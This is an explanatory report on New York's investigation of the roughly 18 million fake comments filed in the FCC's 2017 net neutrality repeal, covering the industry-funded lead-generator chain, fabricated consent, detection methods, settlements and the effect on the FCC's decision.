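# New York's investigation of fake comments in the FCC net neutrality proceeding

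## The 2017 proceeding and how New York investigated it

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, invited public comment on a plan to repeal its net neutrality rules. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. The New York Attorney General investigated where they had come from and announced in May 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, meaning that they had been filed under real people's names without permission or under invented names. A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for about 8.5 million of the fake comments, and one student who opposed the repeal accounted for another 7.7 million.

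Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block, slow or charge extra to favour particular content. The FCC made it binding in 2015, during the Obama presidency, with rules based on Title II of the Communications Act, which covers telecommunications services and lets the FCC regulate providers somewhat like public utilities. The industry sued to stop the rules and lost, according to Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021), written for the Associated Press. After the change of president, a new Republican chairman, Ajit Pai, set out to undo the Title II classification. His proposal, the FCC's *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2017), would move broadband to Title I, where it would be an "information service" under lighter regulation. CommLawBlog's *FCC Begins Rollback of Net Neutrality Rules* (2017) lists among the FCC's grounds the plain wording of the statute's definitions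 and the precedents from before 2015, when both parties had favoured treating internet access as an information service. The commission adopted the proposal on 18 May 2017, with comments due by 17 July and replies by 16 August.

### What a comment is for, and how one got in

Federal agencies make most of their rules by notice and comment, a procedure Congress established in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. *Statement of Ashley Boizelle* (2019), Senate testimony by the FCC's deputy general counsel, divides the procedure into three steps: the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone interested, and publishes a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The agency must consider the comments and answer the significant ones. According to *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, courts treat a comment as significant if it raises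 a relevant point that would require a change in the rule if it were true or if the agency adopted it. If the agency ignores such a comment, a court may overturn the rule. The agency need not answer every comment individually or count them. The government advises commenters that the process is not a vote and that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters.

The statute does not require commenters to identify themselves, so agencies have no duty to check who they are. The FCC did not check. Anyone could use a web form to file a comment in its Electronic Comment Filing System, which holds the official files of its proceedings, called dockets. A short "express" comment required a docket number, a name, a postal address and some text, while an email address was optional.

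People filing many comments had two quicker routes. One was an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer program pass data to another. The FCC had reconfigured its system in 2016 so that automated programs could file this way, and advocacy groups used the API to submit comments they collected on their own websites. The other route was the bulk upload, which the FCC has offered only in this proceeding and the one that produced the 2015 rules. A filer typed or pasted names, addresses and comments into the rows of a template and put the file in an online inbox, and the FCC loaded the contents into the docket. On either route, the person named on a comment might never have used the FCC's system, and whoever compiled the batch vouched for everyone in it.

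Nobody at the FCC tested that assurance. The FCC (2018) told a Senate subcommittee that it had no procedure for validating identities or email addresses and did not limit how many submissions one filer could make. Even in October 2019, Boizelle said the agency was exploring CAPTCHA tests, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs.

The FCC did not remove comments once they were filed. When people complained that someone had used their names, the FCC sent them a standard letter explaining that deleting comments might undermine its legal duty to respond to the issues in the record. It suggested that they file another comment saying that the earlier one was not theirs.

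### Why a state took up the matter

Researchers and reporters noticed the fake comments in May 2017, early in the comment period. On 7 May, the comedian John Oliver had urged his television audience to submit comments. The FCC then blamed problems with its comment system on a cyberattack, but Gizmodo later reported that no cyberattack had happened.

Eric Schneiderman, then New York's Attorney General, described his inquiry in an open letter to Pai on 21 November 2017, the day Pai circulated his final repeal plan to the other commissioners. He wrote that his office had been investigating for six months, which would mean it began in about May. Some of the fake comments used made-up names and addresses, he wrote, but many used those of real people, including tens of thousands of New Yorkers. Madison County Courier's *Tens Of Thousands Of New Yorkers May Have Had Their Identities Misused* reprints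 the letter in full.

That was Schneiderman's basis for investigating. A state attorney general has no authority over how a federal agency makes its rules, but filing a comment under a real person's name without consent is impersonation, which violates New York law wherever the comment is sent. Schneiderman supported net neutrality and said so in the letter. He wrote that his investigation concerned "the right to control one's own identity", which people on either side of the policy had reason to care about.

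In late November, Schneiderman's office opened a web page where people could search the docket for their names and report misuse. By 13 December, more than 5,000 people had filed reports. Common Dreams (2017) published a selection. A son in Albany reported a comment dated 11 July 2017 in the name of his mother, who had died on 8 June. A US Navy sailor was flying from Bahrain to Boston when a comment was submitted in his name. Someone in Rochester found a comment in the name of a 13-year-old. The docket also contained a comment in the name of one of Schneiderman's press staff, listed at her childhood address.

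### The FCC's refusal

To find out who had filed the comments, New York needed records that only the FCC held: server logs, the internet addresses the comments came from and, according to Vice's *The FCC Is Blocking a Law Enforcement Investigation*, details of the keys that identify users of the API. Schneiderman's office asked for records at least nine times between June and November 2017. It approached Pai, three successive acting general counsels and the FCC's inspector general, who investigates fraud at the agency, and offered to keep the material confidential. Schneiderman wrote that he had received no substantive answer.

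The first sign that the FCC might cooperate came on 4 December. Schneiderman was about to hold a press conference with Jessica Rosenworcel, a Democratic commissioner who wanted the repeal vote postponed. Gizmodo reported that the inspector general's office emailed him to offer help after it learned of the event. An FCC spokesperson would not comment on the offer and said Schneiderman's investigation was meant only to delay the vote.

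Three days later the FCC's general counsel, Thomas Johnson, refused in writing to hand over the logs. He argued that Schneiderman had shown no evidence that false names had affected the commission's ability to review and respond to the comments. He said the FCC did not decide by counting the comments on each side and, according to NextTV's *FCC Won't Turn Over Documents to N.Y. Attorney General*, that the draft order neither cited nor relied on the insubstantial comments submitted under many different names. He doubted that a state could investigate a federal rulemaking or compel a federal agency to produce documents. He also said that releasing the logs would expose the system's security measures and compromise genuine commenters' privacy, and that separating the real entries from the false ones would be unduly burdensome, if not impossible.

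Johnson was on firm legal ground about the tally, for the reasons GAO set out, but Schneiderman's case did not depend on the tally. If someone had signed thousands of New Yorkers' names without asking them, that was an offence however the FCC treated the comments afterwards. Chairman Pai also gave the numbers more weight than his lawyer did. According to BuzzFeed News' *14 Groups Have Been Subpoenaed Over The Millions Of Anti-Net Neutrality Comments*, Pai cited the comments as evidence that repeal was popular.

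The argument about burden looks even weaker. One party sends each batch of comments, so batches are easier to trace than single visits to a web form, where it may well be hard to tell a person from a program. FCC staff told Vice's reporter that it would be fairly trivial to identify which groups had used the API to file fakes en masse. The agency seems to have been reluctant to look. Current and former officials told Gizmodo anonymously that the technical staff had orders not to try to filter out suspect comments. They said Pai's staff had worried that any attempt to block fakes would bring accusations that he was censoring net neutrality's supporters.

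Pressure to delay the vote grew in the last days before it. House Democrats asked GAO to investigate, and pointed out that knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a federal felony (House Oversight Democrats, *Reps. Meeks, Cummings, and Pallone Lead Request for GAO Investigation*, 2017). On 13 December, 18 state attorneys general asked for a delay (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *18 Attorneys General Cite Huge Amount of Fake Comments*). The FCC voted for repeal the next day, as scheduled.

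It is unclear how much the inspector general's offer helped New York. Ten months later, Senator Edward J. Markey and two colleagues were still asking the inspector general whether the FCC was cooperating fully with New York and whether it had withheld anything.

### The subpoenas and the final report

By October 2018 the office of Barbara Underwood, who had succeeded Schneiderman earlier that year, had traced suspect comments to bulk uploads and to the service that carried comments from advocacy groups' websites. It had sorted them into four groups, each of which appeared to come from a particular network of advocacy organisations, trade associations and consultants. Underwood could therefore seek evidence from the likely senders instead of asking the FCC who had sent the batches. That month she issued subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, to 14 organisations.

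Most of the 14 had opposed net neutrality. They included Broadband for America, the industry-funded nonprofit that paid for the campaign supporting repeal; the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a conservative lobbying group; and CQ Roll Call, a Washington publishing and advocacy-services firm. Underwood also subpoenaed three of the best-known groups on the other side, Free Press, Demand Progress and Fight for the Future. Receiving a subpoena did not mean a group was accused of wrongdoing. Free Press welcomed the inquiry. Century Strategies, a consultancy run by the conservative organiser Ralph Reed, said the Attorney General should be looking at net neutrality's supporters. Media Bridge, a messaging firm, had boasted in a press release of the nearly 800,000 comments its client American Commitment had submitted. Shane Cory of Media Bridge said he had believed the comments he submitted were real,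 though "bad actors" might have slipped in. He partly blamed agencies for neither verifying identities nor limiting how people filed.

Letitia James, Underwood's successor, published the results on 6 May 2021. She attributed the fake comments supporting repeal to the industry campaign and announced settlements with three of the companies that had produced them. Her office found no organised campaign of comparable size opposing repeal, but it did find the student who had submitted fake comments on that side.

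### What the estimates counted

The Attorney General's count of fake comments grew from hundreds of thousands to nearly 18 million over three and a half years, and the last increase is easy to misread.

| Date | Attorney General | Estimate | What the office was counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2017 | Schneiderman | Hundreds of thousands | Real people's identities misused |
| 4 December 2017 | Schneiderman | About 1 million | Real people's identities misused |
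| 13 December 2017 | Schneiderman | Up to 2 million | Real people's identities misused |
| October 2018 | Underwood | Up to 9.53 million | Real people's identities misused |
| 6 May 2021 | James | Nearly 18 million | All fake comments, in real or invented names |

Through 2018 the office estimated only impersonations, and its later estimates were upper limits. Underwood said "as many as" 9.53 million, which Markey and his colleagues changed to "at least 9.5 million" in the same month. James's later count of nearly 18 million also included invented people, so the increase does not mean that her investigators had found another eight million victims. Most of the impersonations in the final count were in comments that supported repeal. Law & Crime reported that the industry campaign's 8.5 million comments used real people's names and personal details without their knowledge or consent. The fake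 comments against repeal used fake names, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

The two sides had similar numbers of fake comments, with 8.5 million supporting repeal and about 9.3 million opposing it. Of those opposing repeal, 7.7 million came from the student and 1.6 million came from a source that the investigators could not identify. Many of the comments from the unidentified source gave mailing addresses outside the United States. In total, about 17.8 million comments were fake, or four in five of those in the docket. The industry campaign accounted for a little under half of the fakes and a little under 40 per cent of all the comments.

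Somewhat more than 4 million comments remain, and it is harder to establish what the people who wrote them wanted. Researchers at Stanford University, whose study Gizmodo reported in 2018, set aside every comment that repeated another's text. About 800,000 were left, and 99.7 per cent of those opposed the repeal. A majority that large is hard to dismiss, but the method excluded the many real people who sign form letters and would have counted any fake comment with its own wording.

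## How the broadband industry's campaign produced 8.5 million fake comments

Broadband for America, the nonprofit that paid for the campaign, began in 2009. Its members included AT&T, Comcast, Charter, Cox and CenturyLink, and the main trade associations for cable, wireless and telephone companies. In 2017 it spent $4.2 million on comments supporting repeal, or about 50 cents for each of the 8.5 million fake comments. Three broadband companies supplied most of the money. James's office did not name them, but its investigators wrote that the three had more than 65 million American subscribers and a combined market value of about half a trillion dollars, according to MediaPost's *Broadband Industry Financed Phony Comments Against Net Neutrality*.

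### What the industry wanted the comments for

In March 2017, two months before the FCC adopted Pai's proposal, Broadband for America's executives and their lobbying firm discussed the plan by email. They wanted to show widespread grassroots support for repeal. They believed this support, along with press outreach, social media and filings from the industry and free-market economists, would "give Pai volume and intellectual cover". One executive, a former FCC chairman, told colleagues that Pai should have the comments "so he can talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* and Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments* quote these emails.

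Although the FCC does not decide by counting comments, a large number would let Pai claim that the public agreed with him. Broadband for America made that claim itself in 2017, citing a study it had commissioned. According to Next TV's *Cos. Working for ISP-Backed Group Scammed Net Neutrality Docket*, the study's main finding was that 69.9 per cent of comments favoured repeal once "fake and unverifiable" international comments were left out. That calculation apparently still included the millions of domestic comments that the group's own contractors had fabricated.

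### The chain of contractors

Broadband for America's lobbying firm hired lead generators to recruit commenters. These marketing firms collect people's contact details and, in this case, were also supposed to get their consent to a comment in their name. Some of them hired other firms. Gizmodo counted nine firms in the campaign, including several that the investigators did not name.

Opt-Intelligence, one of the campaign's intermediaries, subcontracted work to Fluent, a New York company, and to another intermediary, which hired more firms, including React2Media. Fluent supplied more than half of the campaign's fake comments.

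In another chain of contracts, a political consultancy hired a second company, which hired a small digital advertising company in California. James's office did not name the three companies in 2021, but its description fits a chain that BuzzFeed News had reported two years earlier in *The New Way To Hack Democracy*. According to that article, Ralph Reed of Century Strategies was working for Broadband for America, Shane Cory of Media Bridge was working for Reed, and Cory brought in LCX Digital to find the commenters.

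A lead generator gave its client a list of people who had supposedly agreed to comment. The client passed the list back up the same chain, and someone near the top filed the comments. Cory filed his through the FCC's bulk upload. Everyone above the lead generator relied on a contractor's word that the people listed had agreed.

### How the firms were supposed to get consent

The campaign planned to obtain about 80 per cent of the comments by co-registration, which means showing people a second request while they sign up for a marketing offer. The offers included discounted children's films and free trials of "male enhancement" products. People signing up would also see an invitation to join the campaign against net neutrality. If they accepted, the lead generator would record their consent and pass on the name and address they had just typed, which a contractor would use to generate a comment.

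The other 20 per cent were to come from advertisements on websites. The Californian company said it could place these ads and collect each person's name, contact details and consent. Wireless Estimator's *NY AG fines three companies $615K for faked net neutrality comments* reproduces mock-ups the company made before the campaign, which show banner ads where people could enter their details.

If the firms had followed this plan, the campaign would still have been astroturfing, because the industry was paying for it and hiding its role. Many participants might have cared more about the free trial than about telecommunications law. But they would have agreed to the comment, so nobody would have impersonated them.

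### What the firms did instead

Nearly every lead generator did not ask people whether they wanted to comment. *Millions of fake comments give a glimpse of the telecom industry's dark lobbying machine* (Williams, 2021) reports that the firms copied names and addresses they had bought, or had collected months or years earlier for unrelated marketing, and reported them as the details of people who had just joined the campaign. Investigators found that Fluent "never asked a single person for their consent".

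Firms had an incentive to fabricate consent because copying an old record cost almost nothing, while obtaining real consent meant showing the request to many people until one accepted. Either way, the client received a name and address with an assurance that the person had consented, and could not tell whether this was true without contacting them.

One comment urging the FCC to repeal the rules carried the name of Kenneth Langsam, of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years earlier. He could not have consented through an advertisement in 2017, but a firm copying an old marketing list could easily have picked up his name. Another New Yorker whose name appeared on a comment asked investigators, "Who knows what else has been said falsely under my name?"

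The Californian advertising company told its client that its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but investigators found that none of them had agreed. The company had copied about 1.4 million of the names and addresses from records stolen in a data breach and posted online in 2016, rather than from its own marketing records. It took most of the rest, about 100,000, from a list it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* (2021) identified the company as LCX. James's office named LCX in May 2023, when it announced that LCX and another firm, Lead ID, had each independently fabricated responses for 1.5 million people. Tech Newsday's *Three firms fined for fabricating comments on net neutrality* also reports that LCX took some of its data from a breach file.

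### What outsiders found in the docket

Researchers and reporters had uncovered part of this long before James published her findings. They had no subpoena power, so they worked from the comments themselves.

Jeff Kao, a data scientist, published his analysis on HackerNoon in November 2017. He downloaded more than 22 million comments and counted exact duplicates only once, which left 2,955,182 different texts. Many of those differed by only a few words, so he converted each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning by averaging the numbers that a language-processing program assigns to each word. Comments with similar meanings get similar numbers even if their wording differs. He then ran clustering programs, which group items with similar numbers, and found nearly 150 groups.

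Almost every comment in the largest group supporting repeal was unique, yet they all made the same argument in the same slightly stilted tone. When Kao lined up the sentences, he found a single template with interchangeable phrases. One comment asked the FCC to "undo President Obama's decision to take over broadband". Another asked it to "undo Tom Wheeler's plan to control the Internet". Wheeler was the chairman who had brought in the 2015 rules. Quartz printed a comment that called Obama's decision "a distortion of net neutrality", while BuzzFeed News found the phrase "a exploitation of the open Internet" in many others. The grammatical mistake suggests that a program had inserted a new noun without changing "a" to "an".

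With this technique, a template with ten gaps and four phrases for each gap would yield just over a million different comments. Kao found 1.3 million comments from one template, and none of them appeared more than twice.

Kao's method could show that a program had written the comments and that someone had tried to hide it, but not whether the people named had agreed. Many legitimate campaigns supply text for their supporters, as he acknowledged, and a campaign could in principle vary the wording for people who had signed up. Kao thought fraud was the simplest explanation and called for someone to check the email addresses.

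Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People* (2017) describes two December 2017 surveys of people whose names were on comments. The Wall Street Journal contacted 2,757 of them, and 72 per cent said they had not posted the comments. Startup Policy Lab, a research group, emailed a random sample of 450,000 commenters to ask whether they had submitted the comments in their names. Of those who replied about a comment supporting repeal, 88 per cent said they had not, compared with 4 per cent for comments supporting net neutrality.

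The gap between 88 and 4 per cent exaggerates the difference between the two sides. Most of the fake comments opposing repeal used the names of invented people, who could not answer a survey. People angry about a false comment may also have been more likely to reply. Even allowing for both problems, the 88 per cent is hard to explain if the lead generators had been asking for consent.

BuzzFeed News tried to find out where the names had come from. It asked the FCC for server logs relating to Kao's 1.3 million comments, but the FCC refused. It then obtained the bulk-upload files, which the freelance journalist Jason Prechtel had been the first to get from the agency. The files included the email address of the account that had uploaded each one.

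The reporters searched for the commenters' email addresses on Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether an address appears in any of hundreds of known data breaches. According to the newsroom's published notes, *Analysis of comments submitted to three FCC public dockets* (2019), they drew a random sample of 1,000 addresses from each of the eight largest uploaders, and a further 10,000 from Media Bridge. Media Bridge had uploaded 1.9 million comments, including some duplicates and the comments that Kao had found. In that batch, 94 per cent of the addresses appeared in a single breach, of the data company Modern Business Solutions.

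Media Bridge denied any fraud. Its lawyer argued that a high match rate was a sign that the commenters were real, since most Americans appear in breached databases. That may be true of all breaches combined, but the matches here were to a single breach, which contained about 58 million email addresses according to Have I Been Pwned's *Modern Business Solutions Data Breach*. No other large uploader had more than a 50 per cent overlap with it.

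The postal addresses are even harder to explain away. BuzzFeed News checked 100 of Media Bridge's comments at random and found details that matched the stolen records, including a street address with underscores in place of spaces. A comment from "Luke Skywalker" of Marietta, Georgia, had the same name and address as an entry in the breach. Media Bridge said that every campaign gets a few Star Wars names because people enter their own details. But it would be a strange coincidence if the same person had entered the same false details in both places.

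Almost all of the remaining 6 per cent had also appeared before. In 2016, about 100,000 comments opposed an FCC plan to let cable customers use their own set-top boxes. A year later, 99.9 per cent of the names and addresses on those comments appeared again in Media Bridge's comments on net neutrality. To collect these comments honestly, a firm would have had to find nearly all of the same people again and persuade them to support a different cause.

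These figures agree closely with the ones James's investigators published in 2021. After removing duplicates, BuzzFeed News had about 1.5 million comments, and 94 per cent of that is 1.4 million. Its matching showed where the names came from and which account uploaded them, but not who had copied them. James's office attributed the copying to the advertising company, and Media Bridge is not among the six firms that settled with her.

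### Letters to Congress and the firms' other campaigns

The industry campaign also sent more than half a million fake letters to Congress. Broadband for America's lobbying firm hired Fluent for two letter campaigns, and Gizmodo reported that Fluent was responsible for 360,000 of the letters.

Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns to influence agencies and officials, and James's office found fraud in nearly all of them. According to her announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2021) reprinted, those campaigns produced more than 1 million fake comments on other proposed rules and more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions. The affected agencies included the Environmental Protection Agency and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which oversees offshore drilling. In 2023 her office said LCX had fabricated the responses used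 for about 900,000 comments to those two agencies.

Some legislators noticed the fakes because they knew the supposed senders. In 2017, Texas lawmakers received more than 17,000 letters supporting public subsidies for private schooling and homeschooling. One bore the name of Rick Hardcastle, a former legislator, and went to his successor. Hardcastle said it was fake. BuzzFeed News examined LCX's records of the campaign and found that people had apparently signed as often at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. All 11 signatories from Keene had supposedly used internet addresses belonging to a Major League Baseball company in New York.

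The Texas nonprofit that wanted the letters had hired a consulting firm run by Mary Cheney, a daughter of the former vice president. That firm had hired LCX, which the nonprofit had never heard of. The local district attorney investigated for a year and a half and closed the case without publishing findings.

South Carolina's legislature received a similar batch of emails in 2018, during a dispute over the sale of an energy company. The House majority leader, Gary Simrill, called a friend whose name was on one of them and learned that the friend had not sent it. A source told BuzzFeed News that the industry group behind the campaign had hired Media Bridge, which had again used LCX. The group said it had found "discrepancies" in its vendors' data and would stop soliciting comments this way until better safeguards existed.

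### What the broadband companies knew

James's office did not conclude that the broadband companies or the lobbyists they hired had violated New York law, because it had no evidence that either had "direct knowledge" of the fraud. Several outlets went further than the office did, reporting that the companies had broken no law. The office's inquiries into other parties were still open in May 2021.

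The investigators were nonetheless sharply critical. Soon after Broadband for America began submitting comments, in early May 2017, news outlets quoted people who said that someone had used their names without permission. The group and its lobbying firm discussed these stories in emails that included links to them, Common Dreams (2021) reported. The campaign continued despite months of further warnings. The investigators also objected that the organisers had hidden the industry's involvement and paid "dubious vendors for volume rather than quality".

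People can disagree about what the organisers should have concluded from those stories. In their favour, the plan called for real consent, and a few complaints do not prove that a whole list is false. Ralph Reed's lawyer, speaking for Century Strategies, told BuzzFeed News that the firm had required vendors to collect each person's name, address, email and phone number, and that the vendors had assured the firm they checked these details against public databases. The lawyer said any suggestion that the firm had knowingly used people's names without permission would be false and defamatory.

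Those checks could not have caught the fraud, because a real person's name and address copied from a marketing list will match a public database. To find out whether that person had agreed to comment, someone had to ask them. A few dozen phone calls in May 2017 would probably have been enough, because nearly every lead generator was fabricating responses and almost any sample would have included people who had never heard of the campaign. The finding about direct knowledge still leaves organisers who had good reason to check for consent and, as far as the published evidence shows, did not.

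In a statement quoted in Nextgov's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC's Net Neutrality Rollback* (2021), Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, which had raised the alarm about fake comments in May 2017, called for criminal charges against the people who paid for the campaign as well as those who carried it out. Broadband for America did not respond to BuzzFeed News in 2019 or 2021. AT&T, Comcast and the trade associations NCTA and USTelecom did not respond to questions about James's findings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General*.

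## What happened to the firms and to the repeal

James settled with six of the firms that had supplied the industry campaign's fake comments, three in May 2021 and three in May 2023. They agreed to pay just over $5 million in total, compared with the $4.2 million that Broadband for America had spent on the campaign. Neither round included the broadband companies that had funded the campaign.

### What each firm paid

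| Year | Firm | Payment | Recipient | Fakes attributed to the firm | Payment per fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Fluent | $3.7 million | New York | About 4.8 million comments | 77 cents |
| 2021 | React2Media | $550,000 | New York | About 329,000 comments | $1.67 |
| 2021 | Opt-Intelligence | $150,000 | New York | More than 250,000 comments | Under 60 cents |
| 2023 | LCX | $500,000 | New York ($400,000); San Diego District Attorney ($100,000) | 1.5 million responses | 33 cents |
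| 2023 | Lead ID | $30,000 | New York | 1.5 million responses | 2 cents |
| 2023 | Ifficient | $85,000 | New York ($63,750); Colorado ($21,250) | More than 840,000 responses | 10 cents |

Insurance Journal reports how many fakes James's office attributed to each firm. The 2021 figures count comments, while the 2023 figures count responses, which are records that a person supposedly agreed to join the campaign. LCX and Lead ID were California companies (Khan, 2023, *3 companies to pay $615,000 in NY attorney general investigation*), and the people who ran them were also parties to the agreements. Ifficient was based in Denver.

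It is less certain which firm made which of the two smaller payments in 2021. The order in which Law & Crime lists the firms suggests that Opt-Intelligence paid $550,000 and React2Media paid $150,000. The reverse seems more likely, because James's office said React2Media and Fluent were responsible for millions of fakes in other campaigns.

Broadband for America spent about 49 cents for each of the 8.5 million fake comments. Fluent's settlement came to 77 cents per comment, which was more than the whole campaign had spent and probably more than Fluent had earned, since the 49 cents had to pay every contractor in the chain. Lead ID's settlement came to only 2 cents per response, while LCX paid nearly 17 times as much for fabricating the same number. Settlements often take account of what a firm can afford, which may explain the difference.

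Some payments also covered other campaigns, so the actual amount paid per fake was lower. LCX also fabricated the responses for about 900,000 comments to two other federal agencies, and counting those lowers its payment to about 21 cents per fake. Lead ID fabricated more than half a million other responses between 2017 and 2019, which would lower its payment to about 1.5 cents per fake.

The firms' totals probably overlap too. They add up to about 9.2 million, 700,000 more than the campaign's fake comments. Ifficient was an intermediary that passed on responses from lead generators it had hired, and Opt-Intelligence had subcontracted work to Fluent, so James's office may have counted some fakes against two firms. Some responses may also never have become comments. Shepardson (2021) reported that Fluent had supplied more than 5 million digital signatures, compared with the 4.8 million comments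 attributed to it.

### The legal basis and the promises

James's office had investigated Fluent under two New York laws, according to Fluent's annual report for 2021. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law allows the attorney general to act against repeated or persistent fraud in business. Section 349 of the General Business Law prohibits deceptive practices towards consumers. Neither law concerns federal rulemaking, so James could act against firms that had misused New Yorkers' details without claiming authority over the FCC. The FCC's general counsel had doubted in 2017 that a state could investigate the agency's proceeding.

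Fluent signed an assurance of discontinuance, an agreement in which a company promises to stop a practice and the state settles without a lawsuit. Colorado used the same kind of agreement with Ifficient, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ruling in lawsuit regarding illegal data governance practices* (2023). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called Ifficient's conduct deceptive and unfair.

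The money consisted of penalties and disgorgement. Disgorgement means giving up money earned through unlawful conduct. It is a weak deterrent on its own because a firm that only gives back its earnings loses little by trying, especially if it has a good chance of never being caught. The published totals combine penalties and disgorgement, although Fluent's annual report describes its whole $3.7 million as a penalty.

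The 2021 agreements also required the three firms to reform how they ran any future advocacy campaign. Among other changes, they had to explain more clearly how they would use people's personal information, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC With Fake Comments* (2021). Ifficient must prove to Colorado every year for five years that it complies with state law.

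Fluent said it had already made most of the required changes and that the settlement would have "little impact" on how it served clients. It described the conduct as "legacy practices" from before late 2018. Fluent had received a subpoena from James's predecessor on 26 October 2018, so the investigation may have changed its behaviour well before the settlement.

Two other authorities had looked into Fluent's comments. The US Department of Justice sent the company a subpoena in December 2018, and the attorney general of the District of Columbia sent another in March 2020. In its annual report filed in early 2022, Fluent wrote that neither had contacted it since it settled with New York.

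### The complaint that the industry escaped

Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* argued that the 2023 payments were tiny compared with the value of the policies at stake, and criticised James for again not naming the broadband companies. Fluent's accounts partly support the complaint about size. Its $3.7 million payment equalled about four days of its 2021 revenue of $329.3 million. But the payment was not trivial for Fluent, which made a profit of only $2.2 million in 2020 and lost $10.1 million in 2021. The three broadband companies that supplied most of the campaign's money could easily have afforded it.

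Advocates of net neutrality were angrier about who had paid for the campaign. Craig Aaron of Free Press called it "a massive fraud financed by the nation's biggest phone and cable companies", Common Dreams reported. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future wanted the funders prosecuted and said that letting them off would be "a green light for the rich and powerful to fund criminal activity". In the same statement, printed in Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments*, Greer also asked lawmakers to investigate whether Pai or other officials had known.

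James's office found no evidence that the companies directly knew of the fraud, and an attorney general cannot penalise a company merely because it benefited from a contractor's fraud.

Investigators found knowledge of the fraud as far up the chain as Ifficient, an intermediary. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado marketing company to pay state after violating consumer privacy rights* (2023), Ifficient knowingly accepted names and addresses that two of its vendors had obtained without consent. It then told its client that everyone on the list had agreed, and the client paid it for each name. Ifficient's deception of its client supports the industry's account of what happened.

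Colorado's announcement gives the number of Coloradans affected as 840,000 in its headline and 850,000 in its text. New York reports nearly the same number for all the fake responses Ifficient supplied in a national campaign. Colorado probably presented a national total as a state total.

Greer also argued that if existing laws could not reach the funders, Congress should strengthen them. The lack of evidence does not rebut this argument. A buyer that is liable only for fraud it knew about has a reason not to ask questions. It can hire a consultant, who hires an intermediary, who hires a lead generator, and each contract makes the buyer less likely to learn anything incriminating. The buyer can also replace a lead generator that investigators catch.

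The settlements may still deter other marketing firms. In *Colorado AG Settles With Marketing Company for Privacy Violations* (2023), Troutman Pepper, a law firm that defends companies in such investigations, took Colorado's $21,250 settlement as a sign that attorneys general will pursue privacy violations even when little money is involved. But that warning applies more to the firms that handle the data than to their clients.

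### Whether the fakes affected the decision

The FCC addressed the fake comments in its final repeal order, released on 4 January 2018. Decker's *FCC says fake comments won't delay its net neutrality repeal* quotes the FCC's statement that it had not relied on the "non-substantive comments" that might have carried false names. A week later, in letters to senators published by the FCC (2018), Pai repeated his general counsel's argument that the commission did not decide by counting comments. He added that the commission gave no comment extra weight because of who had sent it, and that it had considered the substantive ones in an order of nearly 200 pages with more than a thousand footnotes. He said he knew of no evidence that false names had affected the decision.

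Michael O'Rielly, another member of the Republican majority, gave a similar account of his vote. In *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* (2018), he said he had long-standing views on the subject but had kept an open mind and read the substantive comments with interest.

The FCC gave three reasons for ending the rules against blocking or slowing internet traffic and charging for priority, none of which depended on how many people supported repeal. It thought that competition, antitrust and consumer protection law, and a requirement for providers to disclose their practices would achieve comparable benefits at lower cost. It found no legal authority for imposing such rules on all internet providers. It also concluded that each rule's costs outweighed its benefits.

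The two Democratic commissioners voted against the order. Clyburn (2017) called it "legally-lightweight" and harmful to consumers. In *Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel, Dissenting* (2017), Rosenworcel counted two million comments with stolen identities and half a million from Russian addresses, and said that 50,000 consumer complaints were missing from the docket. "I think our record has been corrupted," she said, and she criticised the majority for holding no public hearings on the subject and for refusing to help the state investigators.

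Rosenworcel returned to the subject a year later, when the FCC refused to give records about the comments to reporters from The New York Times and BuzzFeed News. By then she could cite Underwood's estimate of up to 9.5 million stolen identities and nearly eight million comments from email domains associated with a website that generates fake addresses. In *Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel, Dissenting* (2018), she said the FCC had based its repeal of the rules on "a public record littered with problems".

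Pai replied that the Russian comments and the nearly eight million from fake email addresses had supported Rosenworcel's side (Fleishman, 2018, *FCC Chair Ajit Pai Admits Millions of Russian and Fake Comments*). His point has some merit, because New York later found similar numbers of fakes on both sides, which makes it hard to argue that they tipped a count towards repeal. But Rosenworcel's complaint was that the FCC had allowed fraud into its record and then obstructed people trying to trace it, which would be a valid complaint whichever side the fakes had favoured.

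The idea that comments are evidence and argument rather than votes supports the majority on the decision itself. The strength of an argument about a statute's wording doesn't depend on who signs it or how many copies are submitted. The Technology Policy Institute's *Critiques of 2017 FCC Comment Process Also Apply to 2014* takes this view of the law but maintains that the integrity of the process still matters. It also found that many criticisms of the 2017 proceeding applied to the 2014 one that led to the net neutrality rules, although form letters had since become harder to identify.

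The value of some comments does depend on who sent them. A customer's report that her provider slowed her service is evidence only if she exists and it happened to her. The 50,000 complaints Rosenworcel mentioned were of this kind. The National Hispanic Media Coalition, an advocacy group, had requested them from the FCC. Pai wrote that the FCC had supplied thousands of documents about them more than three months before the record closed, leaving the group ample time to submit them. A campaign that invented such experiences could mislead an agency even if it did not count comments. The industry's fake comments mostly repeated general claims about Obama and regulation, so they contained little that could mislead the FCC.

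The fake comments probably did not change the result. Pai had proposed the repeal before most of them arrived, and the commissioners voted along party lines. The comments may have been more useful as the political "cover" that Broadband for America had wanted for Pai. Since he had the votes without them, it is impossible to measure how much they helped him.

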